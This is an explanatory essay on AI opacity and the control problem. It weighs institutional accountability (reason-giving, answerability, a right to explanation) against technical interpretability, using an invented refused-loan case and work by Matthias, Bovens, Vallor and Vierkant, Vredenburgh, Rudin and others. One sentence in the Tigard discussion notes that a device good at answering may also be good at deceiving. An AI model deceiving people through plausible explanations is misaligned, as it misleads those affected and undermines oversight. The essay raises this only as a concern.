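# Accountability and explanation to affected people as responses to AI opacity and loss of control

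## The transparency problem, the control problem and the two kinds of remedy

Banks, employers, public agencies and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit payment or an account. Most of these systems use machine learning. Engineers run a program over past cases, and the program adjusts its own numerical settings until its outputs fit the data, so nobody writes out the rules. The resulting system often predicts well, but often nobody can state the rule behind a prediction. One response is institutional and requires organisations to give affected people reasons and a hearing, and to correct errors. Another is technical and aims to make the models understandable and build better tools for supervising them. A third view holds that a system's record in tests matters more than any explanation of it.

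An *AI-supported decision* is one that a model makes alone or that a person makes relying on a model's output. The *affected person* is whoever the decision is about or who bears its consequences.

### A refused loan

In an invented case, a self-employed caterer asks her bank for a loan. The bank's model uses the information on file about her, such as her income, debts and payment history, to estimate a 0.71 probability that she will repay. The bank lends only above 0.80. A clerk sees the score with the word "decline" next to it and declines the loan. When she asks why, neither the clerk nor his manager knows, and the data team can confirm little beyond the score.

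Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write decisions of this kind as a formula. Let x̃ be the data on file, p̂ the model's estimate and τ the threshold. The bank lends if p̂(x̃) > τ and refuses otherwise. The notation separates the places where a refusal can go wrong:

- The file is wrong. It lists a debt that she cleared last year, and without that debt she would have scored above 0.80.
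- The estimate is wrong. People with exactly her features repay 88 times in 100, and the model puts the figure at 71.
- File and estimate are both right, and she would have repaid anyway. If 0.71 is the true rate, the bank turns away 71 good payers in every 100 applicants like her. It does so knowingly, since a lender that works with probabilities has to accept some mistakes.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "epistemically" incorrect when it departs from what the true features and true probabilities warrant, and "normatively" incorrect when it misjudges whether the person would have repaid. All of these errors look the same to the caterer, because in each case she has a low score and no loan.

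"Nobody can say why" also covers three different situations, which Burrell (2016) distinguishes in *How the machine thinks*. In cases of secrecy, the bank or its supplier knows something and withholds it. In cases of lay incomprehension, the bank discloses everything, but the caterer, who is no statistician, can't understand it. Technical opacity comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works, and it prevents even experts from understanding the system. Disclosure cures secrecy, and a good adviser may cure incomprehension, but neither reduces technical opacity. All three are forms of the *transparency problem*: nobody, or not the right people, can tell why a system produced a given output.

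*From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) uses "transparency" for having information and "interpretability" for understanding it. In its more technical sense, *interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, and the word also refers to research that aims at this understanding. Linear models are easy to interpret. In a linear model that scores applicants, for example, an extra thousand in income changes every applicant's score by the same amount, and anyone can read that amount off the formula. A neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted connections, has no formula that can be read this way.

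The *control problem* is that nobody can reliably foresee, steer, stop or correct what a system does. The bank cannot tell in advance how the model will score an unusual applicant, except by running test cases and hoping that real applicants resemble them. The clerk can override the score, but he has no particular reason to do so for the caterer rather than for the next person. If the data team discovers that the model marks down caterers, they have to retrain it and then check what else has changed, whereas in a hand-written program they could find the offending line and change it.

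Transparency and control can fail separately. A bank can switch off a model that it does not understand, which gives it a crude form of control. An engineer may understand exactly why a supplier's model fails but have no authority to change it.

### Knowledge, control and the responsibility gap

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with a man who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If he thought the button was a light switch, it seems we cannot blame him unless his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he had thrown away the operating booklet unread. Most philosophers hold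 that culpable ignorance does not excuse. They disagree about whether blame requires him to have foreseen a broken arm or only that somebody might get hurt. The disagreement matters for AI because people who deploy a model generally know that it will make errors but not which ones.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that neither condition holds for learning machines. With an ordinary machine, he says, the manufacturer specifies in the operating manual what it will do. An operator who switches it on takes over control and responsibility for as long as it behaves as specified. If it doesn't, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. This division of responsibility depends on the manufacturer being able to specify how the machine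 will behave.

The programmer of a hand-written program can inspect each statement and find and fix any error. Matthias describes how this control gradually weakens in systems that learn. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so engineers can only infer its contents by feeding it test patterns. A system that keeps learning after release does so by trial and error, so its makers have to permit errors. If it also operates where its makers cannot observe it, they may discover a fault too late to intervene.

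His best example is an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a business meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias concludes that we cannot justly hold the manufacturer responsible, and that we will not give up such machines either. This leaves a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody seems to have had the knowledge or control needed to be responsible. He thinks good statistics do not close the gap, because knowing how well 97% of lifts perform does not rule out an error in this one.

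If the bank trains its model once and then freezes it, the part of the argument about machines that change in use doesn't apply to the caterer, and only the part about unreadable weights does. Culpable ignorance also weakens the argument, since a bank that deploys a model without testing it looks a lot like the man who threw away the booklet. Matthias concedes something close to this in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for the half-hour wait. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under leading theories and how much we should assign according to robust intuitions. There is no gap when a storm destroys a house, because nobody reasonably expects a culprit. Da Silva reports that some philosophers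 deny that there are gaps at all.

The loan case also involves a human decision-maker, the bank clerk. Matthias rejects having an expert check each output because people build such machines for places where no expert is available, but that reason doesn't apply to a bank with clerks. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that closing the gap often takes a person who is directly responsible for the particular decision, and that a system that gives reasons is often the best way to ensure there is one. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, raises a further difficulty. A recruiter who follows a ranking tool without understanding how it trades experience against skills acts on value judgements she never endorsed. She technically made the decision, but it is less hers than it would have been without the tool, and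 the same is true of a clerk who follows a loan system in this way.

Responsibility could be hard to assign at the bank even if everyone could read the model. A supplier built it, the data team chose the training cases, a committee set the threshold, and a manager told the clerks not to override. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways that it is hard to ascribe responsibility to any of them. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he explains that the search for a culprit can fail because the people who knew of a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. He argues that blaming only the organisation does not help much, because it treats every member as equally guilty or equally excused. He proposes appointing named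 overseers who must watch for structural defects, so that it is clear whom to blame next time. Many hands can produce a responsibility gap, but it differs from Matthias's because the knowledge and control do exist, divided among different people.

### What accountability consists of

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday use, where "accountability" can mean almost anything good about an institution.

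In the loan example, the actor is the bank, and the forum might be an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints), a regulator or a court. The bank must have some obligation, formal or informal, to give an account; one given only when it suits the bank does not count. The bank tells the forum what it did and, if something went wrong, explains why and gives its reasons for thinking its conduct was acceptable. The forum can question the bank further and then passes judgement, after which the bank may face a fine, bad publicity or a reversal of its decision. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and they need not come from the forum itself. Many ombudsmen have no enforcement powers but still get people redress.

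It is also not obvious who should be called to account when many people contribute to an outcome. Bovens lists four options for a forum. It can call to account the organisation, the person at the top, any member for the organisation's conduct as a whole, or each individual for their own contribution.

By this standard, publishing the model's code is not accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it. Nor is consulting customers before the launch, since the bank has not yet done anything to account for. Control is broader than accountability, since head office controls its clerks through orders and software without anybody having to justify anything. The caterer's own position is rather weak. She can ask questions and argue, but she cannot judge the bank with any effect unless a stronger body backs her. Bovens has the same doubt about accountability to clients and citizens in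 general, who often lack the power to judge and sanction.

*Answerability* is the part of accountability that involves a duty to give reasons to someone who may demand them. It is separate from blame and from liability, the legal duty to remedy a harm. Zeiser notes that a manager may take the blame for a decision her employee made. Someone who relied on an opaque system may also be unable to explain the result and still deserve blame for negligence. Like many philosophers, Zeiser uses "accountability" only for blame and sanctions, which is narrower than Bovens's usage. Da Silva doubts that giving reasons can always fill apparent gaps in blame, as some hope, because an explanation does not obviously satisfy a person who needs redress.

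### What the caterer might be asking for

An *explanation* is an account of what led to a decision. A *justification* is an account of why the decision was right, or at least permissible, under the rules that apply. "Your postcode lowered your score" explains the refusal, but may well also show that it was wrong. "We do not lend to people who are unlikely to repay" defends a policy without explaining to the caterer why she scored 0.71. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses "justification" for the defence of a model's use across everyone it might be applied to, and treats this as work for experts. A bank could justify its model in that sense and still be unable to justify this one refusal.

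The bank cannot find the reasons for its decision by inspecting the model's weights, so it will probably give a *post-hoc explanation*, an account that a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards. Such an account is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output. If the bank blames the caterer's debts, but changing them would barely have moved the score, the explanation is unfaithful even if it seems sensible.

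Suppose instead that the bank tells her, correctly, that she would have got the loan with $5,000 more income. That gives her *recourse*, something she can change to get a different decision next time. *Contestation* means challenging the decision already made as wrong, so that somebody reviews it and perhaps reverses it. As Freiesleben and colleagues point out, recourse takes the refusal as valid, whereas contestation starts from the suspicion that it is not. Huang and Grote add that contestation is adversarial and that the bank may have an interest in hiding its errors. They require only evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. If the real problem is a debt on file that the caterer has already paid, the advice about income is true but leads her to fix the wrong thing.

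### The two remedies

The institutional remedy gives duties to the people around the model. Somebody at the bank has to give the caterer reasons, listen to her reply and have the authority to change the outcome, and somebody outside the bank has to be able to take up the case if the bank will not. These duties last as long as the system is in use. Williams and colleagues argue that demands for transparency or interpretability achieve little unless someone can call an organisation to account for ignoring them. They want each scheme to specify who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and by what mechanism. Supporters justify the duty in different ways. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, starts from the person affected.

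The technical remedy works on the AI system itself. Researchers build models simple enough for people to understand, try to work out what happens inside more complex ones, and develop ways to explain individual outputs. They also build tests and monitors that help people notice and stop failures. *Human oversight*, meaning the arrangements by which people review, override or stop an AI system, belongs to both remedies. The clerk can override the system only if the software has a button for it and management lets him press it.

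Someone who puts tested reliability first would ask how often the model errs on applicants outside its training data. On the reasoning Huang and Grote set out, test results are a reliable guide to the model's performance if the test set is large enough and resembles the cases the model will be used on, whether or not anyone can see inside the model. Resemblance is the harder condition to meet, because populations change.

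These positions differ mostly on what happens after the caterer asks her question. The bank may not be able to give her a true answer when its own engineers cannot read the model. Even a true answer might not help her if it tells her how to earn a better score when she needs to know that her file is wrong. Having to answer might make the clerk look harder before he declines the next applicant, or it might only make him better at writing explanations. Her complaint could lead the bank to a fault that affects thousands of others, or the bank could settle with her and leave the model unchanged. A loan is an easy case in one respect, because it involves a known applicant, a known lender and a dated decision. A general-purpose model that people use for many things, or an AI agent that carries out long tasks on its own, can harm people who never applied for anything and would not know whom to ask.

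## The case for answering to the people affected

Defenders of accountability usually start from the caterer. They hold that the bank owes her an answer whether or not anyone can read the model. Many also hold that an organisation will come to run its systems better if it has to keep answering people like her. The first claim is moral, while the second is about cause and effect and could turn out to be false.

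### The person who may ask why

Coeckelbergh accepts that responsibility requires control and knowledge, conditions that go back to Aristotle, and notes that the knowledge condition already gives a reason to want explainable AI. Aristotle includes the instrument a person is using among the things she may be ignorant of. A banker who passes on a model's refusal without knowing how the model reached it is ignorant in this way. But both conditions concern only the agent. Coeckelbergh adds the person affected, whom he calls the "patient" of responsibility, and who can reasonably ask "Why?" A banker who cannot answer fails both to know what she is doing and to give that person an explanation.

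What counts as enough explanation for the caterer depends partly on what she wants to know, and Coeckelbergh recommends asking people in her position. She does not need a complete causal history. People rarely give or expect one in ordinary life, and he would not ask more of those who use AI than of anyone else. He assumes that only humans can be responsible or give reasons, so a human has to answer her. Information the software provides about how it works matters insofar as it helps that person answer. In high-frequency trading, or in military systems that react faster than people can, any answer comes too late, and he thinks society should consider whether to allow that much automation at all.

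This position still depends on some technical success, as Coeckelbergh says. The clerk can answer the caterer only if the system is transparent enough for that purpose.

Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, thinks something is lost when a human answers in place of the machine, because people live with their devices and not with the developers. He borrows the philosopher Michael McKenna's picture of responsibility as a conversation. Someone does something morally significant, the person affected challenges them, and they reply with an excuse, a justification or an admission. On this picture, demanding an answer is already a way of holding someone responsible, even if no blame follows. Tigard also takes up John Danaher's worry that automation cuts the connection between what people do and what happens to them, a connection they need for a meaningful life.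 Devices that act without ever answering to people also cut this connection, in small ways every day.

Tigard proposes building some devices that recognise a demand for an answer and respond to it. A music app could reply that it played a song because the record label paid for the placement. A robotic assistant for an elderly woman could tell her that it dimmed the lights because she sleeps better when the evening routine starts at 19:00. These answers fall far short of explaining a neural network. Tigard limits the idea to personal devices that people use regularly, and he does not insist that anyone should build them. He concedes that machines have no reasons in the human sense, and that a device good at answering may also be good at deceiving.

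A chatbot on the bank's website could tell the caterer within seconds that her debts counted against her, but that would not help her much. The chatbot could not overrule the refusal unless the bank let it. In Bovens's terms, it could pass on an account, but somebody else would have to face the consequences, because a chatbot suffers nothing if its answer is wrong.

### More answerable people than anyone can question

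Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that usually a great many people are responsible for what a learning machine does, whereas Matthias argued that nobody may be. For a person to have what Kiener calls "strict moral answerability" for a harm, it is enough that she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault. The word "strict" comes from strict liability in law, but she owes an answer rather than compensation or punishment, and she can still escape blame by showing that she took due care.

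The main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugs this off as bad luck, he wrongs the parents a second time. Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still counts after someone fails to act on it. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The driver had an obligation to guard against accidents, so the next best thing is to face the parents, tell them what happened and assure them that he had taken care. His answer may be only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Kiener presents this as the best account of such cases, not as a proof.

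Matthias's lift example would probably meet the same test. The manufacturer helped to cause the executive's half-hour wait, and a lift maker presumably has some obligation to guard against long waits. The manufacturer would then owe the executive an answer, even though it could not have predicted this particular wait.

The conditions can make too many people answerable for the same harm. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when its sensors see a clear road, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and neither is less answerable because the other is too, although a bigger contribution may create a stronger duty to answer. Someone whose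 faulty backup system would have caused the crash, but never came into play, is not answerable. Testers, interface designers, safety consultants and executives may also qualify. A victim cannot question them all, and picking a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that people can step forward and take responsibility, which permits others to hold them to it.

An organisation can do much the same in advance by naming the person who will answer, as Thompson proposed for public officials. Making sure that the answer changes anything is harder. The lorry driver can satisfy Kiener's duty without changing anything about the lorry. A bank could also honestly answer each of the thousands more applicants it will score and leave the model as it is. Strict answerability fills the responsibility gap, at least where answers are what people want, but it does not give anyone more control.

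### Why ignorance does not end responsibility

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) connect answering with improvement. They begin by calling the knowledge and control conditions a "red herring", because people fall short of both when they act. Hunger, fatigue, stereotypes and recent impressions influence people's choices without their noticing, and people asked for their reasons sometimes invent them. Some of the research behind this is shaky. One experiment they list found that showing people a national flag moved their votes towards central parties. They acknowledge that researchers dispute how well such results replicate and how much they matter in real life.

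The argument does not depend on most of those experiments. Suppose a clinician misses a diagnosis and her patient is permanently disabled. Even with hindsight, she cannot say why she read the symptoms as she did. Nobody concludes that there is a responsibility gap. She still has to answer for the missed diagnosis, even if she turns out not to be to blame. By the same reasoning, a bank does not automatically escape responsibility because it does not know how its model works.

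This shows that opacity alone does not create a responsibility gap. Opacity may still be harmful, and Vallor and Vierkant accept that AI makes problems of knowledge and control worse. An AI model's blind spots can also affect more people than a clinician's, which affect only her own patients, because a model sold to forty banks has the same blind spots in all of them.

If people know and control so little of what they do, it is not obvious why anyone should hold them responsible. Vallor and Vierkant take their answer from the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who build on P. F. Strawson. Strawson thought a theory of responsibility should start from how people actually treat one another, including their resentment, indignation and gratitude. Vargas and McGeer add that these practices are justified by the kind of people they produce over time. On this view, being responsible is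 a skill that people have to keep up. Vallor and Vierkant say it is more like mountain biking than like being lactose intolerant. People improve at it through feedback from others' reactions. The clinician sees that her patient feels betrayed, and next time she checks her guess with a colleague. She may never find out why she made the mistake, but the theory requires only that she be able to improve.

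It also allows many kinds of answer besides explanations. If I borrow a friend's car and a passing driver scrapes it, I did nothing wrong, but I still owe my friend an account of what happened and help with the police report. Sometimes an injured person wants an apology, a remedy or a reform rather than an explanation. So a bank that cannot explain the 0.71 can still check the caterer's file, correct it, apologise and tell her what it will do differently.

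For Vallor and Vierkant, training a machine to behave well cannot replace improvement in the people who design, use and regulate it. They reject Dane Leigh Gogoshin's argument that a machine that reliably behaves according to moral norms is responsible enough to count as a member of the moral community. In their view, engineers can give a system better tendencies, but the system does not understand why they are better, so it is no more responsible than an asteroid that somebody steers away from Earth.

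### The vulnerability gap

That improvement depends on the decision-maker being open to the other person's reaction. The patient depends on the clinician for her health, and the clinician risks shame, a lawsuit, and the loss of her confidence and professional standing. Vallor and Vierkant call this mutual vulnerability, and they think its absence is the real responsibility gap in AI.

Vallor and Vierkant support this by comparing two more versions of the case. In the second, the patient uploads her test results and an automated system returns the wrong diagnosis. The medical professional behind the system is one member of a team of engineers and data scientists, and only samples its results from time to time. The patient does not know whom to address, and nobody on the team has a particular reason to think they should be the one to answer. In the third, the medical professional has invented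 and built the system and is the only person deploying it. She may understand the wrong diagnosis no better than the team did, but she is clearly the one who has to answer for it. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the main problem with the team was the lack of a person in the right relation to the patient, rather than the lack of knowledge and control.

The two cases differ more than they suggest. The inventor knows no more about this diagnosis, but she can rebuild or withdraw the system, which one evaluator in a large team probably cannot do. Her control over the whole system may be part of why she is the obvious person to answer.

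Vallor and Vierkant use an airline example to show what happens when the person vulnerable to others' anger lacks the power to help them. A stranded passenger complains to a desk agent whose screen shows what the passenger already knows. Ten years earlier, the agent could have called an operations number and argued the passenger's case. Now software rebooks the flights and she has nobody to call. They describe her as "no more than an organic display screen". The passenger's anger at her is unfair and cannot teach her anything useful. They think she suffers a moral injury too, because her job no longer lets her act well when somebody needs help.

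The bank could easily end up the same way. The clerk who hears the caterer has little power, and she never meets the data team, which can change the model. Vallor and Vierkant's theory gives the bank good reason to keep the conversation going for as long as it uses the model, because people improve through repeated feedback, and nobody has to work out how the model reaches its decisions first. But the feedback has to reach people who can act on it. A complaints desk that only listens to angry customers protects the rest of the bank from having to answer to them, and the bank may prefer that.

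Vallor and Vierkant trace the gap to corporations and bureaucracies that divide a decision among many people, and they think AI makes it worse by breaking up tasks that one person used to complete. They doubt that fining the whole organisation would satisfy the victims of grave harm. They also consider Mandi Astola's proposal that groups develop collective virtues, but AI systems often involve several organisations with no shared identity. Even in a well-meaning organisation, the staff may have nothing to offer except a sincere apology. Vallor and Vierkant say they have a diagnosis but not yet a solution. An obvious step would be to give the same people both the duty to hear complaints and the power to change things.

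Whether this would improve decisions is an empirical question, since someone who dreads an angry patient could become more careful or better at hiding mistakes. Vallor and Vierkant argue mostly from examples, and add that reactions help only if they are appropriate and not exaggerated or misdirected.

### A right to reasons

So far, the caterer gets an answer only if someone at the bank is decent enough to give one. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that the caterer has a right to reasons, so the bank may not withhold them at its discretion. In one of Vredenburgh's examples, Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain the results, and Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

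The argument runs in steps:

1. A right limits what decision-makers may do. It needs an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, it has to protect that interest better than the alternatives, and its cost has to be tolerable to everyone concerned.
2. People have such an interest in what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*. This is a cluster of abilities: to have a say in the rules, to plan one's conduct so as to meet them, and to challenge mistakes and unfairness.
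3. The interest becomes weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, because the people in charge have power over others' prospects in life.
4. Secret or unreadable decision rules threaten it, whether they are in a neural network or in a bureaucrat's manual.
5. Explanations protect it at a tolerable cost.

She asks for two kinds of explanation. To argue about a rule or its application, people need a *normative* explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan ahead, they need a *causal* explanation, which gives the rule and what generally brings about the outcome it rewards. The bank might tell the caterer that it counts unpaid debts because they make default more likely, and that people who pay off their most expensive debts first tend to repay new loans. The causal part describes what leads people in general to repay, not how the model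 processed her file, so it differs from telling her that $5,000 more income would have got her the loan.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of wrongdoing is not enough, even if it is easier to produce than an explanation. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible disability discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position don't have a father with legal training and would not know what a red score meant or whether using it was fair.

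The harder objection is that a simple general explanation may be useless to the person who gets it, while a detailed personal one may be too expensive for the institution and too complicated for the person. Vredenburgh settles for high-level descriptions of the rules and free experts who help people use them. She compares these experts to welfare caseworkers. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing.

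Knowing the general rule behind a decision can be enough for someone to find a mistake in their own case. The Australian government looked for overpaid benefits with an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a worker earns $13,000 in half the year and nothing in the other half, when she claims benefits. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income is $500 a fortnight, even in those when she earned nothing, so the algorithm wrongly flags her as overpaid. If she knows the method, she can see the error without an explanation of her own case. Similarly, the caterer could find a mistake if she knew that the bank counts unpaid debts and could check which ones it had listed.

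The answer on cost works only if someone can state the model's high-level rules accurately. Vredenburgh relies partly on simpler models that approximate complex ones, and she recognises that these can give an illusion of understanding. If only inaccurate rules are available, her answer depends on the stakes. The right does not apply to low-stakes decisions. When high-stakes decisions distribute benefits, more abstract explanations may be enough. When they distribute harms or entitlements, the right forbids opaque procedures that prevent people from learning how to meet the rules. She treats credit as an entitlement, so lenders might have to stop using some models. The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg deny that there is a right to explanation.

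Vredenburgh does not think explanations are enough. People cannot use an explanation to overturn a decision if there is no appeals process. Sometimes a society would do better to create more ways to get a scarce good than to explain at length why people failed to get it through the only way available.

### Trust when nobody can foresee the use

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, argue for a similar right but base it on informed consent. A customer consents to a company's use of her data based on some explanation of what the company will do. With machine learning, the company often cannot describe the later uses of the data or the inferences that the system will draw, so both the explanation and the consent are incomplete. Kim and Routledge argue that trust makes up for what is missing. By seeking consent, the company invites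 her to trust that it will follow the rules in situations that neither of them can foresee. She has reason to accept that invitation only if the company shows that it is ready to account for itself afterwards.

They derive two rights from this. A person whom the company has harmed or wronged can demand a *remedial explanation* of what happened and why. A person who has not been harmed can still ask for an *updating explanation* of how the company has used her data, so that she can decide whether to keep trusting it. Trust that was reasonable last year may no longer be reasonable, which supports a continuing duty to explain.

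Their main case is the Apple Card, which launched in August 2019. Jamie Hansson got a credit limit one twentieth of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. To show what a better answer could contain, Kim and Routledge use a model that adds up weighted characteristics:

yᵢ = β₀xᵢ,₀ + β₁xᵢ,₁ + … + β_K xᵢ,K

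Here yᵢ is the decision for person i, each x is one of her characteristics, measured on a common scale, and each β is the model's weight for that characteristic. A *generic* explanation lists the characteristics with the largest weights, while a *specific* one lists those with the largest products βx for this person. Suppose income has a weight of 0.8 and length of credit history a weight of 0.3. An applicant whose income is slightly below average, at −0.1, loses 0.08 points for it. If her credit history is unusually short, at −3, she loses 0.9. The generic explanation would list income first, but the specific one would list her credit history first.

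A neural network does not break down into separate products like this, so the example shows what a good answer would look like more than how to get one from an opaque model. The argument from trust also applies more narrowly than Vredenburgh's. Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis where an organisation can justifiably act without consent, as a tax office does. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest for such institutions, so the two arguments suit different cases, with a bank somewhere in between.

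### Answers owed to the public

Some decisions concern everyone, even people who never receive a decision themselves. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) argues that the authority of those who govern depends partly on whether people can know that those who govern have it. People can't know this without explanations, so those who exercise power owe explanations to the political community. They must in general be able to give the community explanations or the materials to construct them, but they don't have to explain every decision to every person.

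This also applies to private companies when they use computational systems to police behaviour online or determine what information people can reach. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises what Lazar would have them show: the decision rules, the suitability of the training data as evidence, the robustness of the process, and the system's ability to make the right decisions for the right reasons. The summary treats individual understanding as irrelevant, but Lazar's own wording also allows for duties to the individual.

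Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, also writes about government, and asks it to justify its decisions rather than explain the model. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups, and would revoke the visas of those the tool identified. If the department told a student which phrases to delete, she would know how to keep her visa, but she would be letting the state dictate her speech and would be no closer to knowing whether the policy was defensible. Publishing the model's technical details would mainly help experts, who would have to interpret them for everybody else. Even an accurate list of the factors that influenced the model's output might make no sense to the public.

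Pamuk's alternative is a *system-level justification*. Officials have to defend the purpose of the system, what it optimises and how well, and who gains and loses from it, by standards that citizens settle politically. In 2020 the UK government used an algorithm, which Pamuk notes was not machine learning, to assign A-level grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Officials explained that they had wanted to limit grade inflation and preserve past averages. The public could connect those choices to the results and protested, and two senior officials resigned. On Pamuk's reading, the algorithm met Lazar's procedural standards, since it had proper authorisation, followed rules and did not discriminate on legally protected grounds, but people objected because it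 favoured private schools.

Students in the A-level case could compare their grades with what they and their teachers had expected, an advantage that people affected by most systems lack. Rejected borrowers are scattered and rarely know about one another. A justification of the whole system might also do little for the caterer, who needs somebody to look at her file.

### Correction in place of prediction

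Together these arguments support the limited claim that people can be responsible for using a system without being able to foresee each output or explain it afterwards. But there must be identifiable people who hear from those affected when something goes wrong, and who can correct the decision and change or withdraw the system. This kind of control belongs to the organisation and builds up over time. Vallor and Vierkant's minimum condition is that the people involved must not be helpless to improve.

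The accountability position responds to the control problem partly by redefining control, so that it no longer requires people to foresee individual outputs. The position puts pressure on people to steer, stop and correct the system, but does not give them the technical means to do so. The redefinition is reasonable for assigning responsibility, since people hold each other responsible on similar terms. It helps less with the practical problem of making the model do what the bank wants.

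Correcting a system's errors can replace predicting them when people notice the errors, the damage is bearable or reversible, and repair comes soon enough. A wrongly refused loan often meets these conditions because the bank can reconsider the applicant the next week. But if the same fault causes 200 wrongful refusals a month and takes six months to surface, the bank will have turned away 1,200 people by then. Complaints also reveal some errors more readily than others. Applicants who are wrongly refused have a reason to complain, while those who are wrongly given loans will probably keep quiet until they default.

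A better-trained clinician or a corrected system will help the next patient, but not the patient with the permanent disability. For harms like hers, the choice that matters is the earlier one about whether to use the system at all. Vallor and Vierkant discuss the view that deployers are plainly responsible because they chose a machine they knew to be unpredictable, and the usual reply that refusing such machines would sacrifice real gains in safety and usefulness. Choosing between these views requires estimating how often and how badly the system will fail, and people affected by past failures can supply only part of that estimate.

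## The case for technical understanding and oversight tools

Suppose the bank accepts that it owes the caterer an answer, and a senior manager meets her, listens and promises that the bank will do better. If the file lists a debt that the caterer has paid off, the manager can find the error by checking. But if the file is right and the estimate of 0.71 is wrong, the manager has nothing to check it against. Any reason the manager gives for the estimate is a guess, and the promise depends on a data team that cannot find the fault either.

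People who put technical work first generalise from cases like this. They argue that someone who cannot see why a system acted cannot truthfully explain its decision, and someone who cannot steer or stop it cannot keep a promise about its next one. This also challenges Vallor and Vierkant's account of improvement. The clinician who missed a diagnosis can start checking her guesses with a colleague, because the habit that failed is her own. But the manager's feeling bad about the caterer does not change the model's weights, so someone needs tools to find out what is wrong with the model and alter it.

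The manager can truthfully say that the bank refuses everyone who scores 0.80 or less, and how often the model's estimates came true last year, so the claim that she has nothing true to say is too strong if taken literally. But she lacks a true account of why this applicant scored 0.71. Some tools come much closer than others to providing one.

### Models simple enough to read

The most direct solution is to use a model that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for this at a time when many researchers were building tools to explain opaque models. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS, working from data on Broward County, Florida, produced a complete model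 with three rules:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, the two models had similar rates of both kinds of error, wrongly predicting an arrest and wrongly predicting none.

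CORELS looks for the list of rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

(share of past cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point, which is ten more correct predictions per 1,000 past cases. Problems of this type can be extremely hard to solve, but CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

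Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful facts, such as age, income or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. This is good evidence for the technical side's claim about promises, because the engineers improved the system by seeing what was wrong with it.

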